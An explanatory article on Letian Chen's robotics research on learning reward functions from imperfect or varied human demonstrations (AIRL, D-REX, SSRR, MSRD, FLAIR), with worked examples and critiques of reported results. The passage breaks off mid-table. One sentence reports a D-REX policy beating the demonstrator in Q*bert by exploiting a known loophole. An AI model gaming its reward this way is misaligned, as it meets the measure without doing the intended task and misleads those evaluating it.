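# Letian Chen on learning rewards from imperfect human demonstrations

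## Letian Chen's research and the problem of imperfect demonstrations

Letian (Zac) Chen is a robotics researcher who works on learning from demonstration, which means teaching a robot a task by showing it examples instead of writing a program. Chen earned bachelor's degrees in psychology and computer science at Peking University in 2018 and a master's in computer science at Georgia Tech in 2020, then stayed on for doctoral research in Matthew Gombolay's CORE Robotics Lab. The lab's profile page, *Zac Chen*, describes the aim as letting robots learn from humans "in hassle-free ways". This is difficult because people do the same task differently and often do it badly, and the robot still has to infer what they were trying to do.

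Chen's master's thesis, *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2020), already addressed imperfect demonstrations. It contains Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), a method for learning from demonstrators with different styles, and an early version of Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), a method for learning from demonstrators who are not very good. The SSRR paper, *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* by Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), came out later that year. It was one of four nominees for the best paper award at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), according to CoRL's *Best System Paper Award Nominees*.

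Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Letian Chen* (2025) announced the doctoral defence for April 15, 2025, and describes the four projects in the thesis, "Personalized, Safe, and Interactive Robot Programming via Human Demonstrations". The first, which Chen and co-authors published in 2022 as FLAIR, learns from different people in turn and reuses what it learned from earlier ones. The second extends this to tasks such as medicine or planning for a Mars rover, where the robot cannot practise and has only recorded demonstrations. In the third, users define what they consider unsafe, and the system blocks the robot from doing it. The fourth lets a user combine demonstrations with language and correct the robot over several rounds. The committee included Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a co-author of D-REX, the method that SSRR was designed to outperform.

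### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full mug of coffee from the counter to the table. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the mug is, how fast it is moving, and how full it is. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as speeding up or tilting its gripper. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

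A *reward function* scores states or actions by how well they serve the task. Here it might give 10 points for setting the mug down on the table and subtract 1 point for every second and 5 for every spill. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. A careful six-second run with no spills has a return of 10 − 6 = 4. A hasty three-second run with one spill has a return of 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, so the careful run is better under this reward function.

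The formal version is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the probability that this leads to each possible next state, the starting-state probabilities, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sums above ignore the discount. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and the robot uses trial and error to find a policy with a high expected return.

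Writing that reward function is harder than it looks. Most people could not say whether a spill is as bad as a five-second delay, or program the answer if they knew it, but they could carry a mug to the table while the robot records them.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

The simplest way to use such recordings is to copy the demonstrator's behavior. The engineer trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state by finding the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. If all the data come from one person with one policy, then with enough data the model gets arbitrarily close to that policy.

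Copying can work well when recordings are plentiful. As an intern at the self-driving car company Waymo, Chen contributed to a model that learns this way, described in *S4-Driver* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The model predicts a car's next positions from camera images, the car's recent motion and a high-level command about where to go. Training it requires only raw sensor data and the paths the cars took, with no human labels.

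A policy that copies demonstrations is tied to the conditions in which they were recorded. If someone moves the table two metres or uses a heavier gripper to hold the mug, the recorded movements no longer work. Small errors also add up, because each one takes the robot a little further into states that nobody demonstrated, where the model has nothing to copy.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from the observed behaviour, and the robot then trains a policy on that reward. A reward for putting the mug on the table quickly and without spills still describes the task well after someone has moved the table, although the robot has to practise again. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

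This is true of the right reward function, but an inferred one carries over only if it captures the goal and not something that happened to coincide with it. If the table always stood by the window, a reward for bringing the mug to the window fits the recordings as well as a reward for bringing it to the table.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The window is an example of *reward ambiguity*, where many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterizing the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because every trajectory has a return of zero. Under this reward, the careful carrier does no better than a robot that pours the coffee on the floor. IRL therefore needs an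 assumption beyond optimality to choose among the candidates.

One family of methods looks for a reward under which the demonstration beats every alternative by a margin. Chen's work builds on another, which starts from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues. It assumes that people choose better trajectories more often, though not always, and that the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ grows with the exponential of its return:

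$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

If the careful run has a return of 4 and the dash has 2, the careful run is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely. The dash is still possible, so one clumsy attempt does not invalidate the inference.

IRL works in the opposite direction, looking for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most likely. Suppose these two runs are the only options, and someone chooses the careful one nine times out of ten. The zero reward makes both runs equally likely, so it gives this particular record a probability of $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand. A reward that makes the careful run's return higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ gives the record a probability of $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, about 39 in a thousand, which is roughly forty times as likely. Some ambiguity remains, because adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change the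 probabilities.

If a person with an unsteady hand means to be careful but spills in nine attempts out of ten, the same arithmetic wrongly puts spilling 2.2 points ahead. Chen lists tolerance of non-optimal demonstrations as an advantage of the probabilistic approach, which is right for occasional slips but not for people who are consistently bad at a task. The SSRR paper explains this limit by stating that IRL assumes demonstrations are "at least stochastically optimal", which means roughly that people may err at random but lean towards the best behaviour.

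### AIRL

The maximum-entropy formula is also hard to compute. Turning "proportional to" into a probability requires dividing by the total over all possible trajectories, and early methods needed full knowledge of how each action affects the environment. Neither is practical for a robot arm. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which much of Chen's work builds on, avoids both problems by training two models against each other.

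One is a policy, which acts in the environment and produces trajectories of its own. The other is a discriminator, which looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. What makes AIRL a method for learning rewards is the form of that estimate:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $f$ is the learned reward. If the policy takes an action with probability 0.2 and $\exp(f)$ is 0.6, then $D$ is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, which means the action probably came from the demonstrator.

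Training alternates between the two:

1. The policy runs for a while and generates trajectories.
2. The discriminator trains on these and on the demonstrations. It can only improve by changing $f$, so $f$ rises on what the demonstrator did and falls on what the policy did.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to collect more of the new reward $f$, which makes its behaviour more like the demonstrator's. Then the cycle repeats.

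In the ideal case, the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's actions from the demonstrator's, and $D$ is one half everywhere. By the formula, $\exp(f)$ then equals $\pi(a \mid s)$, so $f$ is the log probability that the policy, which now matches the demonstrator, takes that action. This is a good result if the demonstrator is skilled, since what skilled people do often is usually worth doing, but with a poor demonstrator, $f$ is high for their habitual mistakes.

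### Five ways in which demonstrations differ

The traditional remedy for an ambiguous reward is more data. If a hundred people carry mugs to tables in a hundred kitchens, we can rule out the window as an explanation. But more data usually means more people, and Chen points out that more people bring more variety, while standard methods treat all the demonstrations as if they came from one person. The thesis cites earlier work on airline pilots, who flew the same prescribed flight plan so differently that the researchers found it more practical to learn from a single trajectory and discard the rest.

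Chen lists five sources of this variety, or *heterogeneity*:

1. **Strategy.** People do the task in different ways that work about equally well, like the many strokes that return a tennis ball.
2. **Performance.** People do it with different skill, and some or all of the demonstrations may be *suboptimal*, earning clearly less than the best possible return.
3. **Environment.** The same kind of robot makes coffee in two different homes.
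4. **Embodiment.** Two different robots make coffee, perhaps with different joints.
5. **Task.** The tasks are related but distinct, such as making coffee and brewing tea.

Chen studied the first two, arguing that they are the most common in demonstrations recorded in advance. In the thesis, Chen left the other three, which matter more for pooling recordings from many robots in many places, to future work.

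The first two need different remedies. People who use different strategies aren't doing anything wrong, and their differences are worth learning if the robot is to serve people the way they like. When people differ in performance, the robot should end up doing better than at least some of its teachers. Recordings aren't labeled by the kind of difference they show, and in practice people differ in both ways at once.

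The thesis illustrates the first kind with a robot that must get from the top-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right. One person goes right along the top edge and then down, while another goes down the left edge and then right. If the task is only to arrive as fast as possible, both routes are optimal.

The two people's first moves can be described as headings, with right as 0 degrees and down as 90. Many standard models for continuous movement represent the choice of action as a bell curve with one peak. If a single model of this kind is fitted to equal numbers of both demonstrations, its peak is at 45 degrees, so the robot's most likely first move is a diagonal that neither person made. On an empty floor the diagonal is harmless, and even quick, but with a sofa in the middle of the room, which both people were walking around, the robot hits the sofa.

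Chen describes two ways a single-peaked model can fail here. It can fit one person's route and ignore the other's, or it can try to cover both by putting its peak in between, on behaviour that is unlikely for either person. A model with more than one peak could store "right half the time, down half the time". That would handle this grid well enough, because after the first step the robot stands on a square that only one of the two people visited.

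Averaging can also help. Xie and colleagues found that S4-Driver planned better when it sampled several possible paths for the car and averaged them. Its input already includes a command about where to go, so the sampled paths probably seldom differ as sharply as the two walkers do.

In the grid, inferring a reward looks more promising than copying. A reward of −1 for every move fits both people, because on a three-by-three grid each route takes four moves and has a return of −4. The two policies conflict from the first step, but they have the same goal. The shared reward doesn't explain why one person prefers the top edge and the other the left, so MSRD adds a separate reward for each style.

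Differences in skill are harder to handle. A third person might wander about and take eight moves, for a return of −8. One such person among many good walkers does little damage, because the maximum-entropy assumption allows for an occasional bad trajectory. But if everyone wanders, no recording contains the four-move route, and a reward fitted to the recordings favours the detours. To do better than these teachers, the robot has to infer that fewer moves are better from recordings that all contain detours. Chen and colleagues designed SSRR for this case.

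## Inferring a reward from poor demonstrations: Self-Supervised Reward Regression

Even if everyone wanders across the grid, some people wander more than others. If the robot knows that an eight-move route is better than a twelve-move one, it can look for a reward that explains the difference. A reward of −1 per move does, and it also ranks the four-move route, which nobody demonstrated, above both.

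### Learning from rankings

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method built on this idea. A person ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward that gives higher-ranked trajectories higher returns. A single ranked pair rules out the reward that is zero everywhere.

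Policies trained with T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games when the demonstrations were ranked by their true game scores. When crowdworkers ranked the demonstrations by watching videos, they got between 63% and 88% of the pairs right, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Ranking is tedious, though, and many recordings come without it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, found a way to make the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, first copies the demonstrations to get a policy $\pi$, and then replaces a share $\eta$ of its actions with random ones:

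$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) = \eta\, U(a) + (1-\eta)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $U$ picks every action with equal probability, and $\eta$ is the *noise level*. If the copied policy is better than random behaviour, more noise should make it worse, so D-REX ranks trajectories by their noise level. It then trains the reward $R_\theta$ with the same pairwise loss as T-REX. Take a pair in which $\tau_i$ has less noise than $\tau_j$, and write $R_\theta(\tau)$ for the return of a trajectory under the learned reward. The probability that the cleaner trajectory is the better one is

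$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

and the loss is the average of $-\log p_{ij}$ over all such pairs. If the cleaner trajectory's return is 2 points higher, the probability is about 0.88, and a larger gap brings the loss closer to zero.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks, although in one of those eight, the game Q\*bert, its policy did so by exploiting a known loophole.

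### Theorem 1

Chen and colleagues objected that D-REX uses the noise levels only to rank trajectories and ignores how far apart the levels are. Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for three trajectories with noise levels $\eta_1 < \eta_2 < \eta_3$ and returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The theorem concerns the value of $r_2$ that minimizes the loss when the best return $r_1$ and the worst return $r_3$ are fixed.

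Only two of the three comparisons involve $r_2$. With $A = e^{r_1}$, $x = e^{r_2}$ and $B = e^{r_3}$, the product of their probabilities is

$$\frac{A}{A+x}\cdot\frac{x}{x+B} = \frac{A}{x + AB/x + A + B}$$

The loss is lowest when this product is highest, which happens when $x + AB/x$ is smallest. The minimum is at $x = \sqrt{AB}$, so the middle return is halfway between the other two, $r_2 = (r_1 + r_3)/2$, regardless of the noise levels.

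If the clean trajectory has a return of 10 and the fully random one has 0, the loss puts the middle trajectory at 5, whether it contains 1% noise or 50%. But a policy with 1% noise usually does almost as well as a clean one. If the return follows a falling S-shaped curve, $10/(1+e^{20(\eta-0.3)})$, where $\eta$ is the noise level, it is about 9.97 at 1% noise and 0.18 at 50%.

The proof is correct, but it assumes the three returns can vary independently. In D-REX, one neural network computes all three by summing rewards for individual states. A trajectory with 1% noise usually passes through much the same states as a clean one, so the network will tend to give the two similar returns regardless of which values would minimize the loss.

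The 1% example also doesn't arise in D-REX's simulated robot tasks, because Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, including the pair of 0% and 1%. The 1% trajectory is then compared only with the random one. That comparison pushes the 1% trajectory's return up, and no other comparison pulls it down to 5. Chen's master's thesis mentions the 0.3 margin, but its proof uses all three pairs.

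Both comparisons involving the trajectory with 50% noise stay the same, so its value under the theorem is still 5. The loss therefore favours the same halfway point in every task, even where 50% noise ruins nearly all of the performance.

### Fitting the noise-performance curve

To find out what the relation really looks like, Chen and colleagues trained policies to a high level in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, added noise, and measured the true return. The shape of this *noise-performance curve* varied with the task and the policy. They found that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters, described it well:

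$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta - x_0))} + y_0$$

The parameter $c$ sets the curve's height, $k$ sets its steepness and direction, $x_0$ sets the noise level at its midpoint, and $y_0$ sets its vertical offset. The falling curve above has $c=10$, $k=-20$, $x_0=0.3$ and $y_0=0$.

The average $R^2$, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 for the shape that the researchers attribute to D-REX. The sigmoid's high average is partly explained by the Atari games, where the researchers measured only five noise levels, because a curve with four parameters easily fits five points. The robot tasks, with 20 noise levels, are a better test.

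SSRR can't measure the curve this way, because the true return is hidden. It estimates the curve in three phases:

1. **Generate data.** AIRL learns a first reward $\tilde{R}$ and a first policy from the poor demonstrations. SSRR runs this policy at many noise levels and records the noise level, states, actions and first reward of each trajectory.
2. **Fit the curve.** SSRR adds up the first reward over each trajectory and fits the sigmoid to these totals by least squares.
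3. **Learn the final reward.** A new network $R_\theta$ learns to give each trajectory the return that the curve predicts for its noise level:

$$L_{\text{SSRR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau^i}\left[\Big(\sum_{t} R_\theta(s^i_t,a^i_t) - \sigma(\eta^i)\Big)^2\right]$$

Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on $R_\theta$.

Suppose two trajectories both have 20% noise, and the first reward gives them returns of 7.5 and 9.9. The example curve gives both the same target, about 8.8. The curve is not flexible enough to fit such scatter, so it filters out many of the first reward's errors while keeping the overall decline in return as noise increases.

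All of these training trajectories come from a policy that imitates poor demonstrations, or from noisier versions of it. For a policy trained on $R_\theta$ to beat the demonstrator, $R_\theta$ has to depend on something that gets worse with noise, such as the number of moves, and remain accurate when that quantity is lower than in any of the trajectories.

SSRR trains on segments of 50 to 500 steps from 1,000-step trajectories, and scales each trajectory's target by the length of the segment. A 100-step segment of a trajectory with a target of 8.8 gets 0.88. Two segments with the same length and noise level therefore get the same target, even if the robot stumbles in one and runs well in the other.

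### The first reward estimate

The quality of the curve depends on the first reward that SSRR fits it to, and AIRL is poorly suited to providing that reward. AIRL's policy acts without added noise during training, but SSRR uses the resulting reward to score noisy trajectories, which often reach states absent from that training.

Chen's thesis reports a clear failure of this kind on Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward. Chen changed the task so that an attempt continued after a fall, because otherwise a constant reward would have been enough to learn hopping. On this version, neither SSRR nor D-REX learned a reasonable reward, and Chen blamed SSRR's failure on AIRL's first estimate.

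The thesis therefore replaces AIRL with a variant called OP-AIRL (Optimality-Parameterized AIRL), which trains on noisy data from the start. It adds noise to the policy and also to a copy of the demonstrator, and includes the noise level in the discriminator:

$$D = \frac{(1-\eta)\exp(f(s,a))}{(1-\eta)\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Without noise, this is ordinary AIRL. As $\eta$ approaches 1, the data have less influence on the reward $f$, and fully random behaviour has none. With OP-AIRL, SSRR's learned returns on the modified Hopper had an average correlation of 0.906 with the true returns, compared with 0.024 for D-REX on the same data. The final policy's average return was 2,611, compared with 1,029 for the demonstrations.

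In the published SSRR paper, Chen and colleagues used another variant, Noisy-AIRL, which leaves the demonstrations as they are and adds noise only to the policy. The discriminator's loss becomes

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\eta(a \mid s)}\log(1 - D(s,a))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The fraction $\pi/\pi_\eta$ is an *importance weight*, which makes up for the fact that the noisy policy takes some actions too often. With four possible actions and 20% noise, an action that the policy itself would take 1% of the time comes up 5.8% of the time, so it gets a weight of 0.01/0.058, or about 0.17. The weight corrects for the random actions but not for the unusual states they lead to, so the reward still gets practice in those states.

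### Results in simulation

Chen and colleagues compared SSRR with D-REX on the modified Hopper and two other simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The task for all three is to move forward. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, they gave both methods noisy trajectories from the same three sources: Noisy-AIRL, plain AIRL, and the copied policy that D-REX normally uses. The table shows the correlation between learned and true returns, averaged over five datasets, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

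| Task | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL data | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL data | SSRR, AIRL data | D-REX, AIRL data | SSRR, copied policy | D-REX, copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | 0.813 | 0.797 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.615 | 0.335 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues summarize this as a correlation of about 0.95 for SSRR "versus ~0.75 for prior work". The second figure favors D-REX, because for Hopper it uses the 0.797 that D-REX reached on AIRL data. With its own copied policy, D-REX scored −0.023 on Hopper, which would lower its average to about 0.48. But SSRR did just as badly on data from the copied policy, so the problem was that policy and not D-REX's loss function.

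With plain AIRL data, SSRR's correlation is only about 0.02 higher than D-REX's on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The gap is larger on Ant, but SSRR's 0.615 is no better than the 0.621 that D-REX got from its own data. SSRR clearly beats that score only with Noisy-AIRL, which raises its correlation to 0.970. Much of the improvement over D-REX therefore comes from better data, although D-REX could not make use of that data on Ant.

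The researchers then trained policies on the learned rewards and measured their true returns:

| Task | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | D-REX policy | SSRR policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

SSRR's policies achieved about three times the return of the demonstrations and nearly twice that of D-REX's policies. For each method, however, the researchers picked whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the ground truth, which someone teaching a real robot would not have. This selection probably helped D-REX more than SSRR, whose five correlations were close together, but it means that the returns come from a favourable pick rather than a typical run.

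The demonstrations came from agents whose training on the true reward was stopped early, not from people. These agents' mistakes may be quite unlike those of a person with a bad habit. Suppose everyone who crosses a room makes the same detour past the window. Adding random actions makes that detour rarer, so a reward fitted to score noisier trajectories lower could give credit for the detour.

### Table tennis

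Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to return a table tennis ball with topspin. They guided the arm through five strokes that were slow, barely cleared the net and had little spin. They could not use random joint speeds on a real arm, so they created nine noise levels by adding zero to eight random disturbances to the movement.

The SSRR policy succeeded in 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% for AIRL. Its returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations. The speed figure covers ten successful strokes and excludes misses.

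The abstract also reports 40% more topspin. The researchers measured spin by how fast the ball accelerated downward, which rose 14%, from 319 to 364 pixels per second squared. Gravity accounts for part of that acceleration, so spin may have increased by more than 14%, but the researchers don't show how they derived the 40%. The return under SSRR's own learned reward rose by about 40%, from 62 to 86, but the policy was trained to increase that return, and a higher return is only weak evidence of more spin.

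### Other ways to use degraded behaviour

A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) pointed out two problems with random noise. Its effect depends on when it occurs, since a random action matters little while the robot is idle. It also doesn't produce the worst behaviour. A HalfCheetah that acts randomly stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards earns even less reward.

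Their extension, S3RR (Systematic SSRR), trains several AIRL policies and handicaps some more than others. One version gives the weaker policies fewer demonstrations, another gives them smaller networks, and a third uses a penalty that pushes more of their network weights to zero. The degree of handicap replaces the noise level, and the rest of SSRR stays the same.

On HalfCheetah, the penalty version reached a correlation of 0.996 and a return of 8,022, far above SSRR's 2,853. The SSRR figure is the same as in the 2020 paper, which used a different demonstration, so the comparison is rough. On Ant, policies from all three versions earned about 950, less than the average demonstration's 1,298. The handicaps didn't always work as intended. The policy performed well with the penalty set to 1 or 100, but acted randomly at 10.

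These results also cast doubt on correlation as a measure of success. On HalfCheetah, the version with fewer demonstrations averaged a correlation of 0.936, almost the same as SSRR's 0.941, but its policy scored only 573, less than the average demonstration.

Huo, Wang and Xu agreed in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning* (2023) that D-REX wrongly ignores the distance between noise levels, but they criticized SSRR's sigmoid because it needs refitting for each task and has no theory behind it. Their method, LERP, keeps D-REX's pairwise loss and divides the difference between the two returns by $\sqrt{\log \eta_i - \log \eta_j}$, where $\eta_i$ is the higher noise level. For noise levels of 50% and 45%, this multiplies the difference by about 3.1, so a small gap in returns is enough to keep the loss low. For 95% and 5%, the factor is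 about 0.6, so the gap has to be larger.

LERP had the highest return on 10 of 12 tasks. On pairs with similar noise levels, its reward picked the better trajectory 82.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for D-REX, which supports the criticism behind Theorem 1. But LERP, too, applies one rule to every task. It treats the step from 5% to 10% noise like the step from 50% to 100%, which would be wrong for a policy whose performance holds up under a little noise and then drops sharply. LERP is hard to compare with SSRR because Huo and colleagues show SSRR only as a curve in their plots and leave it out of their results table.

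Several recent papers use the older methods as benchmarks. *SPLASH!* (2025), on long tasks, uses D-REX, and *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses T-REX, on the grounds that D-REX keeps the same loss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead studies which rewards remain possible given a stated limit on how far from optimal the demonstrator may be.

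*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises two objections to D-REX that also apply to SSRR. First, performance in complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases, whereas the sigmoid SSRR fits can only fall or only rise. Second, D-REX assumes demonstrations of a single kind, and SSRR likewise trains one AIRL policy on all the demonstrations.

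## Separating the task from each demonstrator's style

When AIRL learns from people with different styles, it tends to settle on one style and ignore the rest. Its reward then mixes the goal of the task with that style and gives inaccurate scores to people who work differently. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) introduced MSRD, which is designed to learn the goal and the styles separately.

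### A shared reward and a reward for each style

MSRD assumes that someone who uses strategy $i$ is trying to maximize

$$R^{(i)}(s,a) = R^{(0)}(s,a) + \alpha_i\,\tilde{R}^{(i)}(s,a)$$

Here $R^{(0)}$ is the *task reward*, which is the same for everyone, and $\tilde{R}^{(i)}$ is the *strategy reward*, which expresses one style. The researcher sets the weight $\alpha_i$ in advance. Each reward is a separate neural network.

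This equation alone doesn't separate the task reward from the strategy rewards, because MSRD could leave the task reward at zero and put everything into the strategy rewards. To prevent this, MSRD adds a penalty to AIRL's discriminator loss that grows with the size of the strategy reward. The task reward isn't penalized, so MSRD can reduce the penalty by moving anything all the strategies have in common out of the strategy rewards and into the task reward.

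MSRD trains one policy per strategy. It runs AIRL's training cycle on each strategy in turn, updating that strategy's reward and the shared task reward, and trains the strategy's policy on the two rewards combined. The task reward is therefore trained on all the demonstrations, and each strategy reward only on demonstrations of that strategy.

One of the test tasks is to balance a pole on a cart by moving the cart left and right. The ground-truth reward is highest when the pole is upright. Suppose one demonstrator keeps the pole leaning slightly left and another keeps it leaning slightly right, and that the combined rewards in the first two rows below explain what they do:

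| | Left lean | Upright | Right lean | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaner, combined reward | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Right-leaner, combined reward | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Task reward | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Left-leaner, strategy reward | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Right-leaner, strategy reward | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the weights are 1 and the penalty is the square of the strategy reward, the task reward that minimizes the total penalty is the average of the two combined rewards. This average peaks when the pole is upright, although neither person held it upright. In the real experiment, the learned task reward similarly peaked close to upright, while strategy reward 13 was higher for leaning left and strategy reward 4 was higher for leaning right.

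### When everyone leans left

Now suppose the second demonstrator leans left too, so that both combined rewards are 8, 7, 2 and 0. MSRD can copy these numbers into the task reward and set both strategy rewards to zero, which reduces the penalty to zero. The task reward then includes the preference for leaning left, so a robot trained on it will lean left.

More demonstrators don't help if they all lean left, and a few who lean right aren't enough either. If 3 out of 20 lean right, the average reward is 7.1 for leaning left and 7 for staying upright, so the task reward is still higher for leaning left. With 4 out of 20, the average for leaning left drops to 6.8.

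In effect, MSRD defines the task as whatever the demonstrators have in common. This works when their habits differ enough to cancel out, but it treats a shared habit as part of the task. Sometimes that is correct, for example if everyone leans left to avoid a shelf on the right, but the recordings would look the same if leaning left were only a habit.

### What MSRD achieved

Chen and colleagues tested MSRD with 20 strategies on the pendulum and two strategies, hopping and crawling, on a version of Hopper. The demonstrators were simulated agents trained on the ground-truth reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another. On the pendulum, the task reward MSRD learned correlated with the ground truth at 0.998, compared with 0.51 for AIRL. On Hopper, the correlations were 0.943 for MSRD and 0.89 for AIRL.

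The researchers also scored every pendulum strategy with every strategy reward. The matching strategy scored highest for 16 of the 20 rewards, compared with about one expected by chance.

These tests suit MSRD unusually well because the researchers combined the task reward and the diversity bonus linearly, as MSRD's equation does. The demonstrators therefore maximized a shared reward plus an individual one, but people's preferences may not combine linearly.

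In the third test, ten graduate students guided a robot arm by hand through three table tennis strokes (push, slice and topspin), each on the forehand and the backhand. After about 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. Nobody knows the true reward for this task, so the researchers tested the learned task reward by editing nine successful demonstrations to look as if the ball had not been returned. The average reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, which suggests that it reflects whether the ball was returned.

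The students played the strokes the researchers assigned, and the researchers kept only recordings in which the ball landed on the other side and the stroke looked right. This met two requirements of MSRD. First, every demonstration needs a label naming its strategy. Chen's master's thesis calls this a "clear drawback" because people find it hard to put numbers on a demonstration that mixes several strategies. Second, the demonstrators must be nearly optimal, because any mistake they all make goes into the task reward, as the left lean did.

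### Learning without labels: FLAIR

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, removed the need for labels. Their method, FLAIR, takes demonstrations one at a time and keeps a library of policies, one for each strategy it has found so far. Suppose the library contains topspin and slice, and a new user demonstrates a push:

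1. **Try a policy mixture.** FLAIR picks random weights that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for topspin and 0.4 for slice. In each state, both policies propose an action and the robot performs the weighted average. If the topspin policy would tilt the paddle 20 degrees forward and the slice policy 10 degrees back, the mixture tilts it 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 degrees forward.
2. **Measure how far off it is.** FLAIR runs the mixture and compares the states it passes through with those in the demonstration. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. On the pendulum, FLAIR tries up to 2,000 sets of weights.
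3. **Accept a close match.** If the divergence is below a threshold, FLAIR stores the weights and trains no new policy.
4. **Otherwise, train a new policy.** FLAIR runs AIRL on the new demonstration. If the resulting policy is closer to the demonstration than the best mixture was, it joins the library as a new strategy. If not, FLAIR keeps the mixture after all.
5. **Update the rewards.** FLAIR trains the task and strategy rewards with MSRD's loss, using the "pure" demonstrations that each founded a strategy, together with a rule that covers the mixtures.

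The robot in the earlier grid example ran into the sofa because it, too, averaged two people's actions. FLAIR guards against this by running each mixture and rejecting those that stray from the demonstration. That requires a simulator, or a place where a bad attempt does no harm.

The rule for mixtures is called *between-class discrimination*. If a stroke has weight $w$ on topspin, the topspin reward should make it $w$ times as probable as the pure topspin demonstration. Under the maximum-entropy assumption, probability grows with the exponential of the return, so

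$$w = \frac{e^{R(\tau_{\text{mix}})}}{e^{R(\tau_{\text{pure}})}}, \qquad R(\tau_{\text{mix}}) = R(\tau_{\text{pure}}) + \ln w$$

where $R$ is the return under the topspin reward. A half-topspin stroke should therefore score $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, below the pure one, and a stroke with 10% topspin about 2.3 below. A stroke with no topspin should score as low as possible.

Chen and colleagues present this as a lemma, but they prove it by assuming that the mixture weight equals the ratio of probabilities. That need not hold, because the weight describes an average of two movements. Someone who plays topspin won't necessarily make a stroke halfway between topspin and slice half as often as a pure topspin stroke, and may never make it.

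The rule still helped on the pendulum, where it raised the average true return from −129.6 to −38.5. The task reward's correlation with the ground truth hardly changed (0.954 without the rule and 0.953 with it), so the gain probably came from clearer strategy rewards.

### FLAIR in simulation

Chen and colleagues compared FLAIR with AIRL and MSRD on the pendulum and two harder tasks: Lunar Lander, which involves landing a spacecraft, and Bipedal Walker, which involves making a two-legged robot walk. Each task had ten demonstrations from simulated agents. The table shows the average true returns and the number of strategies in FLAIR's library at the end:

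| Task | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR | FLAIR's strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | −172.7 | −166.4 | −38.5 | 6.3 |
| Lunar Lander | −7,418 | −9,895 | −6,347 | 5.3 |
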